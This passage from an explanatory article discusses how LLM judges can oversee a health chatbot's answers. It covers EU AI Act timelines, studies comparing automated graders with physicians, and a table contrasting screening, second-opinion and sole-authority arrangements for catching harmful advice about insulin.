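These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as certain medical devices. A health chatbot that falls into neither group wouldn't be subject to them. The same regulation weakened a broader duty on AI literacy, so organizations must now take measures to support their staff's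 understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

### When the alternative is no expert at all

The best argument for a simulated expert is that a real one often isn't available. A small charity with a health chatbot may have no dietitian. In the opening example, a judge that misses 40% of the harmful answers still catches 120 that would otherwise have reached patients.

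Some judges are much better than that one. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader marked 1,296 criteria and agreed with the majority of three physicians with a kappa of 0.86. The physicians averaged 0.81 when each was compared with a reference based on the other two. *JHealthBench-L* tested nine grader configurations against physicians' labels, and all nine had a higher F1 score (0.80 to 0.85) than physicians had with one another (0.76). Buckley and colleagues point out that a judge calibrated on physicians' scores also allows studies that would need far more grading than physicians could do.

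These graders applied a written rubric, which is easier than noticing a danger nobody has listed. Bokov and colleagues recommend keeping physicians as the main reference and testing a judge separately on each criterion. The test also needs examples that weren't used to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge of software projects agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune its prompt, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

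Whether an imperfect judge prevents harm also depends on what would happen without it. If the charity would run its chatbot anyway, the judge reduces the number of harmful answers from 200 to 80. If the charity launches the chatbot only because a judge is checking it, users receive 80 harmful answers that they wouldn't have received otherwise. The chatbot may still be worthwhile for its good answers, but in that case the charity can't count the 120 blocked answers as harm prevented.

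### Screening, second opinion or sole authority

A judge can screen answers for an expert, give a second opinion after the expert has read them, or decide alone. To compare these arrangements, we can reuse the judge from the opening example and assume that an expert misses 10% of the harmful answers she reads, never rejects a good one, and recognizes a danger when the judge flags it in a second opinion.

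| Arrangement | Harmful answers reaching patients | Good answers blocked | Answers the expert reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No oversight | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge decides alone | 80 | 98 | 0 |
| Judge screens, expert reads what it flags | 92 | 0 | 218 |
| Expert reads everything alone | 20 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Expert reads everything, judge gives a second opinion | 8–20 | 0 | 10,000, and about 100 of them twice |

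Screening makes good use of the expert's time. More than half of the 218 answers she reads are harmful, whereas 218 random answers would contain only about four harmful ones. But nobody reads the 9,782 answers that the judge passes, and 80 of them are harmful. Spot checks are necessary but can miss a problem this rare. A random check of 200 passed answers has about a one-in-five chance of finding no harmful ones.

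A screening judge should therefore flag answers readily, even if that lowers its agreement with experts. With the stricter judge, the expert would read 680 answers, and 29 harmful ones would reach patients, 10 that the judge missed and 19 that the expert missed. Since most of the judges Philipp and colleagues tested hardly ever abstained, the hospital should also send every answer about insulin to the expert, whatever the judge's verdict.

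The safest way to use a simulated expert is as a second opinion, because it can add a warning without removing the expert's own check. Its value depends on whether the judge and the expert miss different things. The judge catches 12 of the 20 harmful answers that the expert missed if their errors are unrelated, but none if it has the same blind spots. The expert should record her verdict before seeing the judge's, so that a confident approval can't influence her first reading. This arrangement saves no expert time, so it suits decisions that an expert would have made anyway.

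Letting a simulated expert decide alone is reasonable when its mistakes would do little harm and are easy to reverse, as when it chooses which of two safe meal plans is easier to read. It is much harder to justify for advice about insulin, because the patient may act on a wrong answer before anyone else sees it. If no expert is available to review the answers, the chatbot could follow a rule that an expert writes once, which is to decline to advise on skipping meals and tell anyone who takes insulin to contact their diabetes team.
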